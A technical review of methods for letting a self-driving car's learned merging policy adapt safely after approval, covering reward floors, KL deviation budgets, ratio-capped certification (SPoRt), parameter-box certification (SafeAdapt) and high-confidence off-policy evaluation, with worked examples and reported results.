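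A second test used a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Ordinary training made the baseline worse on average and produced the lowest possible score in the worst 10% of runs. With a threshold of at least 8, bootstrapping improved both the average and the worst 10%.

The thresholds that work in such experiments are far below those that the proof requires. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the guarantee to give the number of records needed for every action that the learner may change:

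N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / p).

Here V is the largest possible total reward, ζ is the tolerated shortfall, p is the probability that the guarantee fails, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The grid world has 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and V = 1. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, before counting any estimated improvement, requires a threshold N of about 33 million. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20.

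A count threshold also puts no limit on some deviations. In the lorry example, the car stops waiting altogether, which puts it at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the approved policy. "Enough data" means enough to estimate average reward, which may be far too little to rule out collisions. With 50 collision-free records, the upper bound on the collision rate from the 3/n rule is still 6%. The change plan called for 15,000 such records, and the car would need that many for each action in each situation.

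Counting past experience is hard for a car with cameras, because it never sees exactly the same scene twice. For the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states as partial matches. But two road scenes can look almost identical and differ only in whether a lorry driver can see the car. A similarity measure that doesn't capture this difference would overstate how much relevant experience the learner has.

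### Keeping reward above a floor

Instead of limiting the policy, engineers can limit how much reward the learner loses while it experiments. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that at every time t,

expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × expected reward of the baseline over the same time.

The fraction α is the loss the operator will tolerate. At the start of each stretch of driving, the algorithm proposes a new policy based on optimistic estimates of the world. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward from this policy and all earlier ones. If that total is above the floor, the car runs the new policy; otherwise, it runs the baseline.

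Running the baseline builds up a surplus above the floor for later experiments. With α = 0.05 and a baseline that earns 1 per trip, 1,000 baseline trips allow 52 consecutive trips that earn nothing. When Garcelon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated stock-ordering problem, it stayed above the floor throughout. The same learner without this constraint fell below the floor much of the time early on, particularly when α was small.

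A reward floor does not guarantee safety, because a car's average reward can rise even as it crashes more often. Suppose the approved car earns a reward of 1 per trip and crashes once in 10 million trips. An adapted car saves time and earns 1.02 per trip, but it crashes once in 10,000 trips and earns nothing on those. Its average reward is about 1.0199 per trip, well above the floor, yet it crashes a thousand times as often.

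A large penalty for crashing helps, but not enough. With a penalty of 10,000 per crash, the adapted car falls below the floor. But for a car that gets a reward of 1.02 per trip and crashes once in a million trips, the penalty averages only 0.01 per trip, so it still scores higher than the approved car despite crashing ten times as often.

The guarantee covers expected totals and holds only with high probability, so it provides little assurance about any particular trip. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) tightens it by applying the floor to every episode. A car's earlier good trips could then no longer offset a run of bad ones, but a trip could still meet the floor on expected reward while carrying a small chance of a crash.

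Garcelon and colleagues also assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. This is reasonable for a warehouse, which can recover from running out of stock, but false after a fatal crash. They point out that switching back to the baseline may not restore its performance at once, because the experiment may have led to a state the baseline would never have reached. For example, a car might return to its approved policy when it is already halfway into a short gap.

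*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes a floor of this kind, which restricts the learning process, from constraints that the final policy must satisfy on separate signals. The merging car needs both restrictions on the same signal, its collision rate, which must stay within its limit during and after learning.

### Fine-tuning under a deviation budget

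Much recent work takes a policy already trained on recorded data and improves it through further experience. This resembles an approved car that keeps learning, although the starting policies in these studies have passed no safety assessment. Some restraint has usually helped. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared training with no penalty on KL divergence from the pretrained policy, a constant penalty, and a penalty that fades during training. With no penalty, the learner had large catastrophic failures in all three tasks. The fading penalty gave the best compromise, and it protected the learner more when the pretrained policy was good. In a certified car, however, a fading penalty would remove the restraint just when the policy had moved furthest from the one covered by the safety evidence.

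Too much caution at the start can also hinder learning. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, found that a pretrained safe policy sometimes learned more slowly than one trained from scratch. Its safety cost stayed far below the limit while its reward hardly improved, because pretraining had produced high cost estimates for any unfamiliar action. Chen and colleagues got much better results by correcting the estimates before fine-tuning and adjusting the weight on safety costs more quickly. But they report that the corrected estimates tended to be over-optimistic about unfamiliar actions, which they welcome because it encourages exploration. The approval process for cars on public roads exists to prevent such over-optimism about untested actions.

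Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching, the 2026 method of Dong and colleagues, comes closest to a working deviation limit. It measures distance from the fixed pretrained policy, so its reference does not drift. The policies it trains start from random noise and refine it into an action over ten steps. The algorithm adds up the KL divergence over all ten, which gives an upper bound on the divergence between the final actions. It compares a running average D of this total with a budget ε and sets

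λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − ε)).

Dong and colleagues used the same kind of adjustable weight, λ, but built it into the process that generates the actions, where a higher value directly weakens the push away from the pretrained policy. In an ordinary penalty, λ multiplies a term that competes with the reward, and a strong enough reward signal can override it. On two simulated robot-arm tasks with a divergence budget of 0.1, their version stayed close to the budget, while with the ordinary penalty the divergence rose well above it.

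In two runs on each of ten tasks, with a budget of 0.5, the average gap between the actual divergence and the budget was 5.0% of the budget, and 95% of the gaps were below 12.7%. This is good control for a neural network in training, but the divergence hovers around the budget and sometimes exceeds it. A regulator who wanted a ceiling of 0.5 would have to set the budget lower to allow for these gaps.

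A KL budget of 0.5 is loose by the standards of a safety case. Two bell curves of equal width with that divergence have centres one standard deviation apart. The budget also applies to an average over a batch of situations, smoothed over time, so the divergence in any one situation can exceed it.

The method's main achievement is better performance. On 50 simulated tasks, it reached an average success rate of 68% before any online learning, compared with 46% for the strongest rival. The best budget varied by task. In one puzzle, cutting it from 4.0 to 0.5 reduced success from 99% to 62%. In a giant maze, online learning was slow with a budget of 0.5, so Dong and colleagues raised it to 3.0 when online learning began, and success soon reached about 98%. Developers will face the same pressure to loosen the budget for a deployed car, since a tight budget limits the car most where it has the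 most to learn.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) limits the total deviation instead of the average. Its card-playing program sums the KL divergence from a frozen policy over all the decisions in a session, and the total may not exceed a budget B. If the merging car took a short gap with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1, each decision would add about 0.012 to the total. With B = 0.1, the car could make eight such decisions before it had to follow the approved policy exactly.

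This kind of ledger supports a proof as well as a training rule. If other players respond as before, the probability of any outcome in a session can change by at most √(B/2). For this bound to keep the extra collision risk of a merge below the change plan's limit of 0.1 per million, B would have to be 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A single decision at 0.15 would exceed that value of B by a factor of about 600 billion.

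## Two methods that certify every policy within a limit

Most of the training methods above keep a learner near a reference policy without establishing how safe the result will be. Two recent methods certify a set of policies before learning starts, so that a car could adopt any policy in the set without a new assessment. SPoRt (Cloete and colleagues) limits how much more likely each action may become, while SafeAdapt (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) limits the parameters of the neural network. SafeAdapt works quite differently from SafeAdapt-Poker, which adds up KL divergence over a session. The SPoRt and SafeAdapt papers report only small simulations.

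### How SPoRt bounds the base policy's failure rate

SPoRt starts from test evidence about the approved policy, which Cloete and colleagues call the base policy. They run it for N episodes, each comparable to one merge, and count the episodes that break a safety rule. If none does, they use the formula behind the 3/n rule, (1 − ε)ᴺ = β, where ε is the bound on the failure rate and 1 − β is the confidence. If k episodes fail, the equation becomes

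Σ (N choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, with i running from 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate were ε.

Cloete and colleagues derive these formulas from the scenario approach, a method for making decisions from random samples. Engineers choose the best design that satisfies N sampled conditions, then bound the chance that the design will violate a new one. If the problem is convex, which roughly means it has no misleading local optima, the bound depends only on N and on how many quantities the engineers adjusted. They don't need to know how the samples arise, which helps when the samples are other people's driving. SPoRt adjusts a single quantity, the worst safety score among the episodes, so the formula is short. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) applies the scenario approach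 to safety over an unlimited time.

Cloete and colleagues ran about 10,000 episodes with β set to one in ten million and obtained a bound of 0.009. By the formula above, that corresponds to roughly 45 failures, so the "safe" base policy failed about once in 220 episodes. That failure rate would be far too high for a car, but it is good enough for testing the method.

### Capping the policy ratio

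If no action becomes more than ρ times as likely at any of H decisions, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most ρᴴ, as the multiplicative bound showed. SPoRt applies this factor to the measured bound:

adapted policy's bound = ε × ρᴴ.

Because this holds for every policy under the cap, a single round of tests certifies all of them. The learner can even choose its policy after studying the test results, because the statistical claim concerns only the base policy and the guarantee for the others follows from it mathematically. If each policy were instead judged directly on the test results, choosing afterwards would bias the evidence, since a learner that tries enough policies will find one that looks safe by luck.

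The software enforces the cap at every decision by projecting the learner's probabilities onto the set the cap allows. If the approved policy merges with probability 0.1, the learner's unconstrained probability is 0.4 and ρ is 1.5, the car merges with probability 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

For accelerations drawn from a bell curve, the software must solve a small optimisation problem. This takes milliseconds on a desktop computer, and if the calculation fails, the software can use the base policy. As before, the new curve must be narrower than the approved one. When ρ is close to 1, the centre of the curve can move by about ln ρ standard deviations under the formula. With the approved standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² used earlier, a cap of 1.01 allows a shift of 0.002 m/s², which is too small for passengers to notice.

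A more erratic approved policy has a larger standard deviation, so the same cap gives it more room to change. A car that always does the same thing in the same situation could not adapt at all. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend a "fairly exploratory" base policy. However, the cap gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to submit a car that drives less consistently.

### Learning under the cap

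Engineers can train a new policy separately and project it to within the cap when they deploy it, or train it under the cap from the start. To do the second, Cloete and colleagues modified proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm published by Schulman and others in 2017. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It gives no further incentive for a change once the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability under the policy that collected the data leaves a narrow range, here 0.8 to 1.2.

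Projected PPO calculates this ratio from the projected policy, because that policy controls the car. This keeps the learner's own network close to what the projection permits, and the network learns which improvements remain after projection. Only projected policies control the car, even during training, so the certificate covers that period too.

The experiment used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a circular hazard. The learner's reward favoured getting there quickly. Cloete and colleagues tested each cap on 1,000 episodes:

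| Cap on the policy ratio | Certified bound on failures | Bound from the test episodes | Average length of successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.009 | about 0.025 | 14.0 steps |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | about 0.025 | 13.7 steps |
| 100, with Projected PPO | no information (above 1) | about 0.025 | 12.0 steps |

Saving 2.1% of the journey time means accepting a certified bound on the failure rate about eleven times as high. At a cap of about 1.25, the bound reaches 1, which any policy satisfies, so the certificate is uninformative at that cap and above. The worthwhile saving of 14.3% came at a cap of 100.

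The test episodes give a bound above 0.009 even for the unchanged base policy, mainly because it is based on a tenth as many episodes, but it hardly changes as the cap rises. This is good evidence that ρᴴ greatly overstates the danger in this task. However, getting that evidence required driving with each adapted policy, which a certificate was supposed to make unnecessary.

The way the policy was trained also mattered. With the same cap of 100, a policy trained separately, without accounting for the hazard, saved 19.3% of the time but broke the safety rule far more often. Its average path ran straight through the hazard, while that of Projected PPO's policy passed close by it. A loose cap therefore doesn't make an unsafe policy safe, and the good results at 100 depended on training that the certificate doesn't describe.

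The bound also applies to each episode separately, so the number of failures it permits grows with the number of training episodes. Projected PPO trained for 30,000 steps, or roughly 2,100 episodes at 14 steps each. A certified failure rate of 0.1 would permit about 210 failures during that training.

### From 21 decisions to 600

The figures above depend on a time limit, H, of only 21 steps. To get there, Cloete and colleagues made the robot decide a tenth as often as the simulator's default, then shortened the time limit. The base policy had trained with a limit of 100 steps but usually finished in about 14. A shorter limit reduces the exponent in ρᴴ, but more episodes run out of time and count as failures. The team compared the possible limits and found that 21 allowed the largest cap, 1.246, before the certified bound reached 1. Trying up to 100 limits on the same data raises the chance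 of a misleading bound to at most one in 100,000.

Driving offers less scope for such savings. If a regulator allowed the guaranteed failure rate to rise tenfold over a minute, or 600 decisions, ρ could be at most 1.004. A merging probability of 0.1 could rise only to 0.1004, and the centre of the acceleration curve could move by only 0.0008 m/s². With one decision a second, the cap on ρ would be 1.04, but a car at 30 metres per second would travel 30 metres between decisions.

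Certification would also require more testing. A base bound of 3 failures per million needs a million merges without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 5.4 million at the confidence that Cloete and colleagues used. A tenfold allowance would then raise the certified bound to 30 failures per million. SPoRt is much more plausible for a policy that makes a few discrete choices, such as which gap to take, while the steering and braking software stays frozen.

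### Elastic weight consolidation and its limits

SafeAdapt addresses a different danger, called catastrophic forgetting. When a neural network learns a new task, training often overwrites parameters that an old task needed. For example, a car that spends months on empty roads might forget how to approach a queue of stopped cars.

The standard remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare to anchoring each parameter with a spring. While the network learns the new task, the algorithm minimises

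new-task loss + (λ/2) Σ kᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The stiffness kᵢ is the parameter's Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly changing that parameter affects the network's output probabilities. Parameters that were important for the old task get stiff springs, and the rest can move freely.

Elastic weight consolidation works well on average. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a program on ten Atari games in turn. It never learned to play more than one with ordinary training, but learned several with elastic weight consolidation. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting on image tasks but slightly slower learning of new ones.

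A strong enough reward can still outweigh the spring, though, as it can any penalty. If the new task pulls on a parameter with a steady force g, the parameter settles at a distance of g/(λkᵢ) from its old value. Doubling the reward doubles that distance, and the method does not identify the distance at which the car becomes dangerous.

### SafeAdapt's box of safe parameters

SafeAdapt, by Anisimov and colleagues, sets hard limits on changes to the policy instead of penalising them. It requires a labelling function, which marks an action as unsafe in a given state if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. In a grid world with holes in the ice, the function marks any step towards an adjacent hole as unsafe. The program applies the function to every state and lists those with at least one unsafe action, along with the safe alternatives. Because the list covers all such states, SafeAdapt's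 guarantee, unlike the earlier ones, isn't weakened when an adapted policy visits different states.

The program then searches for a box around the original parameters, with a lower and upper limit for each, such that every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every listed state. Because the box contains infinitely many policies, the program checks them all together using interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers.

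Suppose the merging car's score is w·g − b, engineers label merging into any gap of 1.7 seconds or less as unsafe, and the box allows w between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 1.9 and 2.1. At a gap of 1.7 seconds, the highest possible score is 1.1 × 1.7 − 1.9 = −0.03. Because this is negative and shorter gaps score even lower, every policy in the box waits at all the unsafe gaps. The car may still learn to take gaps as short as 1.73 seconds. If the box allowed b to be as low as 1.8, the highest score at 1.7 seconds would be 0.07 and the check would fail.

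To find a large box, the algorithm widens the limits while a penalty for violations pushes them back, much like the adjustable safety weight described earlier. It then checks the finished box separately. Learning uses ordinary PPO, except that the program clips every update to stay inside the box. If an update would set b to 1.85, the program sets it to 1.9 instead.

### The threshold M/(1 + M)

A network usually has more than two actions, and "the most probable action is safe" is a yes-or-no condition, which gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Anisimov and colleagues instead use the total probability of all the safe actions. They need to know how high this total must be to guarantee that the most probable action is safe.

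Suppose a state has M safe actions with a total probability above M/(1 + M). Their average probability is then above 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action must be safe. The number of safe actions varies between states, but M/(1 + M) rises with M, so the threshold for the largest number is high enough for every state.

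A lower threshold could let unsafe policies pass. With two safe actions, the formula requires their total probability to exceed 2/3. If their probabilities are 0.38 and 0.23 and the unsafe action has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61, but the car would choose the unsafe action. The condition also rejects some safe policies. If one safe action has probability 0.4 and two unsafe ones have 0.3 each, the car would choose the safe action, but the policy fails the test.

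### What happened on the ice

Anisimov and colleagues trained a policy to cross a four-by-four frozen lake, then moved the holes and let it adapt. They repeated this with ten random seeds and tested the adapted policies on both lakes:

| Training on the new lake | Critical states handled safely, original lake | Safe trips, original lake | Reached original goal | Reached new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
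| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After unconstrained training, the policies still chose safely in 88% of the critical states, but nine of the ten fell through the ice, because forgetting the safe action on one square of the route is enough to cause a fall. Elastic weight consolidation kept six of the ten safe. Ten seeds are few for comparing methods, but SafeAdapt's perfect score follows from the proof and doesn't depend on the sample.

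One SafeAdapt policy no longer reached the original goal. The certificate only rules out labelled actions, so a policy that wanders on solid ice without reaching the goal still satisfies it. A self-driving car that never merges would also satisfy it.

In a second game, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples on a five-by-five grid and avoids poisoned ones. Every method made only safe trips on the original layout, so checking completed trips alone would have passed them all. But the policies from unconstrained training and elastic weight consolidation would have chosen an unsafe action in 7% of the critical states, which their routes didn't reach. SafeAdapt's policy chose no unsafe actions in the critical states and matched the best reward on the new layout, 0.96. The box kept the policy safe on the original layout, but its reward there still fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after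 unconstrained training.

The comparison becomes starker on larger lakes with a different pattern of holes:

| Grid | Safe trips on original lake: unconstrained | Elastic weight consolidation | SafeAdapt | SafeAdapt reached new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The other two methods always reached the new goal. SafeAdapt sometimes failed to reach it on the largest grid, an early sign that the box can exclude the policies a learner needs. Even the largest grid had only 64 squares, and the network also received a signal identifying which frozen lake it was on, which made adaptation easier. A car receives no comparable signal identifying traffic like that in the approval tests.

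### What the certificates would cover on a slip road

The two certificates leave different gaps. The table applies them to the merging car:

| Situation | SPoRt | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|
| The car chooses actions at random while learning | Covered | Not covered |
| A danger takes several seconds to develop | Covered, because SPoRt counts failures over whole episodes | Covered only if the labels look that far ahead |
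| A new kind of vehicle appears on slip roads | Covered only within a proven limit on how much traffic changes | Not covered |
| Drivers behind stop making room | Covered only within such a limit | Covered only if the labels remain correct |
| The approved policy never acts at random | Covered, but no adaptation is possible | Covered |

SafeAdapt's proof assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, but PPO learns by sampling from all of them. This is a serious gap for online adaptation. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold allows the unsafe action a probability of almost 1/4. If the car can only merge or wait and merging is unsafe, the certified policy may still merge with a probability of nearly 1/2. A car that sampled its actions at that rate would almost certainly make at least one unsafe merge in ten such situations. The method may also sharpen the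 probabilities before it checks them, in which case the car could sample unsafe actions even more often.

Anisimov and colleagues intend the certificate for a finished policy, for which the assumption is reasonable. A manufacturer could use SafeAdapt to retrain the policy centrally, then have its cars take only the most probable actions. To cover learning on the road, engineers would have to require that safe actions have a total probability of, say, 0.999999 under the probabilities the car actually uses, which would shrink the box.

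The labels are hard to supply for a car. Anisimov and colleagues' rule checks one step ahead, which is enough for an agent that can stop on any square, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 8 m/s² needs 3.75 seconds, or about 38 decisions, to stop. When a collision is one decision away, no action can prevent it, yet the method requires every listed state to have a safe action. Engineers would therefore have to label states several seconds before a collision, which requires a model of how the car brakes and how other road users respond. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, a runtime filter that blocks dangerous actions.

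SafeAdapt also certifies safety only against the original task's hazards. The proof does not cover the new lake's holes, which the agent learned to avoid by trial and error. The certificate thus protects against forgetting, and a car adapting to unfamiliar traffic would need a separate safeguard against new hazards.

SPoRt's theorem can cover changed traffic if the cap also applies to other drivers' responses, but the bound then grows quickly. If no response becomes more than 1% more likely and the policy doesn't change, the bound is still multiplied by about 390 over 600 decisions. A response that never occurred before, such as a scooter rider crossing the slip road, has an infinite ratio, so the theorem gives no bound. A manufacturer can calculate these ratios for its own policy but not for other people, because it doesn't know how likely they are to act in each way.

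### Scaling the box to a camera-equipped car

SafeAdapt needs a list of every critical state, which a car with cameras can't provide. The method it builds on partly avoids this problem by checking the certified box on a sample of cases and adding a margin for sampling error. For a measure between 0 and 1, the margin is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of cases sampled and β is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed this method for image and text classifiers in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, and they mention the FDA's advice on planned modifications as one use for it.

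This margin is adequate for a classifier that must stay 90% accurate, but far too wide for rare dangers. Certifying an error rate below 1 in 5,000, the collision rate that the illustrative change plan required for short gaps, takes about 37 million cases even if all of them pass. Engineers could do better by checking only whether the interval bounds certify the whole box in each case. If they do in each of 15,000 fresh road scenes, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the box is safe in all but at most 1 scene in 5,000.

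That sounds better than it is, because a car making 600 decisions a minute meets 5,000 scenes in just over eight minutes. The sample would also have to come from the scenes the adapted car will meet, but beforehand the manufacturer only has scenes from the approved car, a problem the exhaustive list avoided.

The interval bounds get looser in large networks. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) calls them "sound, if generally loose", meaning that they never certify a dangerous policy but reject many safe ones. Suppose two units in a network always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two values as independent. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep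 network may become effectively frozen, with only the last ones free to learn.

For a car, this might be acceptable. The layers that recognise lorries and lane markings could stay as approved, and only the final layers, which choose the car's action, would adapt. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did much the same with an 18-layer image classifier, retraining only its last layer after the first task. Tighter bounds would help too. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends CROWN, a method for computing such bounds, to networks whose parameters are ranges. Anisimov and colleagues note that methods of this kind could replace theirs but would need more computation.

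### Setting the cap from data

The most direct attempt to loosen SPoRt's bound comes from Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*. They also cap the ratio between a new policy and a safe one, but they choose the cap from recorded outcomes instead of assuming the worst. Their starting point is an identity for a single decision:

expected loss under the new policy = average of (policy ratio × loss) under the safe policy.

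Suppose in a million merges, drivers behind braked hard 10 times after a merge into a short gap and 90 times after a merge into a longer one. The new policy makes short-gap merges 1.5 times as likely and barely changes the rest. SPoRt would multiply the total of 100 by 1.5 to get 150. Reweighting each event by its own ratio gives about 15 + 90 = 105.

Prinster and colleagues start from the safe policy and raise the cap step by step, with a correction for the limited data, as long as every policy so far stays within the user's tolerance. Simply picking the policy with the highest cap and an acceptable estimate would favour policies whose estimated harm was low only by chance. When the system runs, it proposes actions and rejects some at random so that the accepted ones follow the capped policy. The user states a tolerable rate of harm, and the procedure works out the permitted deviation. A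 regulator would find this much more natural than choosing a KL budget.

The guarantee has limits that matter for cars. It covers the expected loss, averaged over the data that the procedure might have collected, so one unlucky calibration can exceed the tolerance, whereas SPoRt's bound holds with a stated confidence. Reweighting also cannot get a tighter bound from 1,000 collision-free short-gap merges than the 3 per thousand that they already gave. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on answering medical questions, choosing which data to collect and designing biological molecules. In the molecular task, moderate risk control improved results because the program spent fewer trials on molecules that could not work. A failed trial there wastes time and money, which is far less serious than a collision.

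Two other recent papers replace SPoRt's compounding factor with an added term. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) calibrates a guarantee under one policy and carries it over to the next by adding an offset for how much the policy change could worsen a score computed from each trip. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly handles changes in the surroundings. It bounds the violation rate by the original rate plus L times the size of the change, where L measures how sensitive safety is to the change.

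Neither formula grows exponentially with the number of decisions. But someone has to estimate the offset or L, and for a merging car both depend on how the drivers behind it react to behaviour they haven't yet seen. An error of one in a million in that estimate would be ten times the extra risk the change plan allows.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) addresses a more tractable change, from a simplified model of a machine to its full dynamics. The loss of safety depends on how closely the low-level controller follows the policy's commands, and engineers can compensate by setting a stricter limit in the simplified model. A manufacturer can measure on a test track how well a car's brakes and steering follow commands, but it has no comparable way to measure how other drivers respond to an adapted policy until the car is driving among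 them.

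## Testing a changed policy before it takes control

A manufacturer can let the learning algorithm propose any new policy, instead of limiting every update, and give that policy control of the steering and brakes only if it passes a test. Until a new policy passes, the car follows the approved one, so the approval evidence still applies. Safety depends on whether the test distinguishes worse policies from better ones.

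The test that requires the fewest resources uses trips the approved policy has already driven. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation because it uses data from one policy to evaluate another.

### Reweighting logged trips

The method extends to whole trips the reweighting that Prinster and colleagues used for a single decision. A trip's weight is the product of the candidate's policy ratios at every decision:

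w = [π′(a₀ | s₀) / π(a₀ | s₀)] × [π′(a₁ | s₁) / π(a₁ | s₁)] × …

Suppose the approved policy takes a short gap with probability 0.1 and the candidate policy would take it with probability 0.15. If the car let two short gaps pass and took the third, the trip's weight is (0.85/0.9)² × (0.15/0.1), or about 1.34. If it let all three pass, the weight is about 0.84. Engineers score each trip between 0 and 1, multiply the score by the trip's weight and average the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected score without letting the candidate drive.

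The estimate requires a log of the probability the car gave to each action it took. Other drivers must also respond as they did before, and the approved policy must have some chance of taking each action that the candidate takes.

The weights can become enormous because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 50 decisions gives a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so one unusual trip can count as much as a hundred ordinary ones. Subtracting a sampling margin from the average weighted score gives a lower bound on the candidate's true score. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as does the one Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used. If weighted scores can reach b instead of 1, the margin is b times as wide, and shrinking it to the same size takes b² times as many trips. The table gives the number of trips needed to reduce the margin to 0.01 at 95% confidence.

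| Largest ratio at each decision | Largest weight over 50 decisions | Logged trips required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 15,000 |
| 1.01 | 1.64 | 41,000 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 206 million |
| 1.5 | 638 million | 6 × 10²¹ |

Closeness to the approved policy is therefore useful even without a formal deviation limit, because it makes old trips informative about the new policy.

In practice, few trips come near the largest possible weight. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) simulated 100,000 trips of 20 decisions each, in which an underpowered car tries to climb a hill. A weighted score could in theory have reached about 2.5 billion, but the largest was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality uses the theoretical maximum, so it gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, even though the score cannot be negative. The researchers derived a better bound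 that cuts off extreme values, in this case at about 100. Cutting them off can only lower the average, so the lower bound is still valid. The new bound was 0.154, compared with an average of 0.191.

### Releasing a policy only if it passes

The same researchers turned this bound into a release rule in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user chooses a minimum acceptable score and an error probability δ, which was 0.05 in their experiments. The algorithm then works in three steps:

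1. It searches one-fifth of the logged trips for a single promising candidate.
2. It reweights the other four-fifths and calculates a lower bound on the candidate's score.
3. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in control.

The chance of releasing a policy whose true score is below the minimum is then at most δ. Testing only one candidate, on separate trips, matters because testing two on the same data could double the chance of an error.

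Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the bound. The method that cuts off extreme values makes no false assumptions but requires the most data. Student's t-test assumes the average follows a bell curve. The bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to see how much the average varies. The t-test and the bootstrap usually give tighter bounds, but their error rates can exceed δ.

In the hill-climbing task, the strictest method found a safe improvement with 900 trips. It needed 400 when the algorithm searched only blends of the original policy and a new one, which kept candidates closer to the original when data were scarce. The rate of wrong approvals was below 0.6% in the hill-climbing task and zero in a small grid world and an advertising task.

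These results are encouraging for average reward, but collisions are too rare to show up in a few hundred trips, unlike late arrivals or missed clicks.

### What a clean log can prove about collisions

When the score is a collision rate, some of the method's errors become dangerous because they make a candidate look safer than it is. If the candidate swerves in a situation where the approved policy never does, no logged trip shows what happens next, so the estimate leaves out any collisions that follow. Cutting off large weights also lowers the estimated collision rate. When the score is a reward, these errors are cautious, because they make the candidate look worse than it is.

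*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the release test to safety costs, using a t-test on the deployed policy's trips to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. This could work for hard braking, which happens often enough to measure. But if a million logged merges include no collision, every weighted cost is zero. Because the data have no variation, the upper bound is also zero, which would certify any candidate as perfectly safe.

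SPoRt avoids this with a known limit on the policy ratio. If the car makes one decision per merge and the candidate raises the probability of taking a short gap from 0.1 to 0.15, a factor of 1.5, the 3/n bound becomes 4.5/n. In that case, 4.5 million merges without a collision would show a collision rate below one in a million.

Engineers could instead give each safe merge a score of 1, so that any situation missing from the log counts against the candidate. But the weights in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is so much larger than a one-in-a-million risk that the test would require about 75 billion logged merges. Driving the candidate itself would require 3 million merges without a collision. Old logs are useful for rejecting candidates that brake too hard or wait too long, but for collisions they add little to what a limit on the ratio already guarantees.

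### Repeating the test every night

A car that keeps learning will keep proposing new candidate policies. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, or less than three weeks of nightly tests, and no longer guarantees anything.

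The manufacturer can compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the error for a whole year at 5%, each nightly test would need a δ of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. The bound for a collision-free record would rise from 3/n to 8.9/n, so each test would take about three times as many miles. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method that also divides the allowed error among its tests. The method kept the rate of wrong approvals at or below 5% in more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data.

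Finding fresh data is harder. The repeated version of the 2015 algorithm discards its test trips after accepting a policy. The researchers preferred a variant that keeps them, because its test set grows each round. However, the same trips then influence which candidates the algorithm proposes and are also used to test those candidates. The researchers expected the resulting bias to be small, and their measured error rates support that, but the variant's strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

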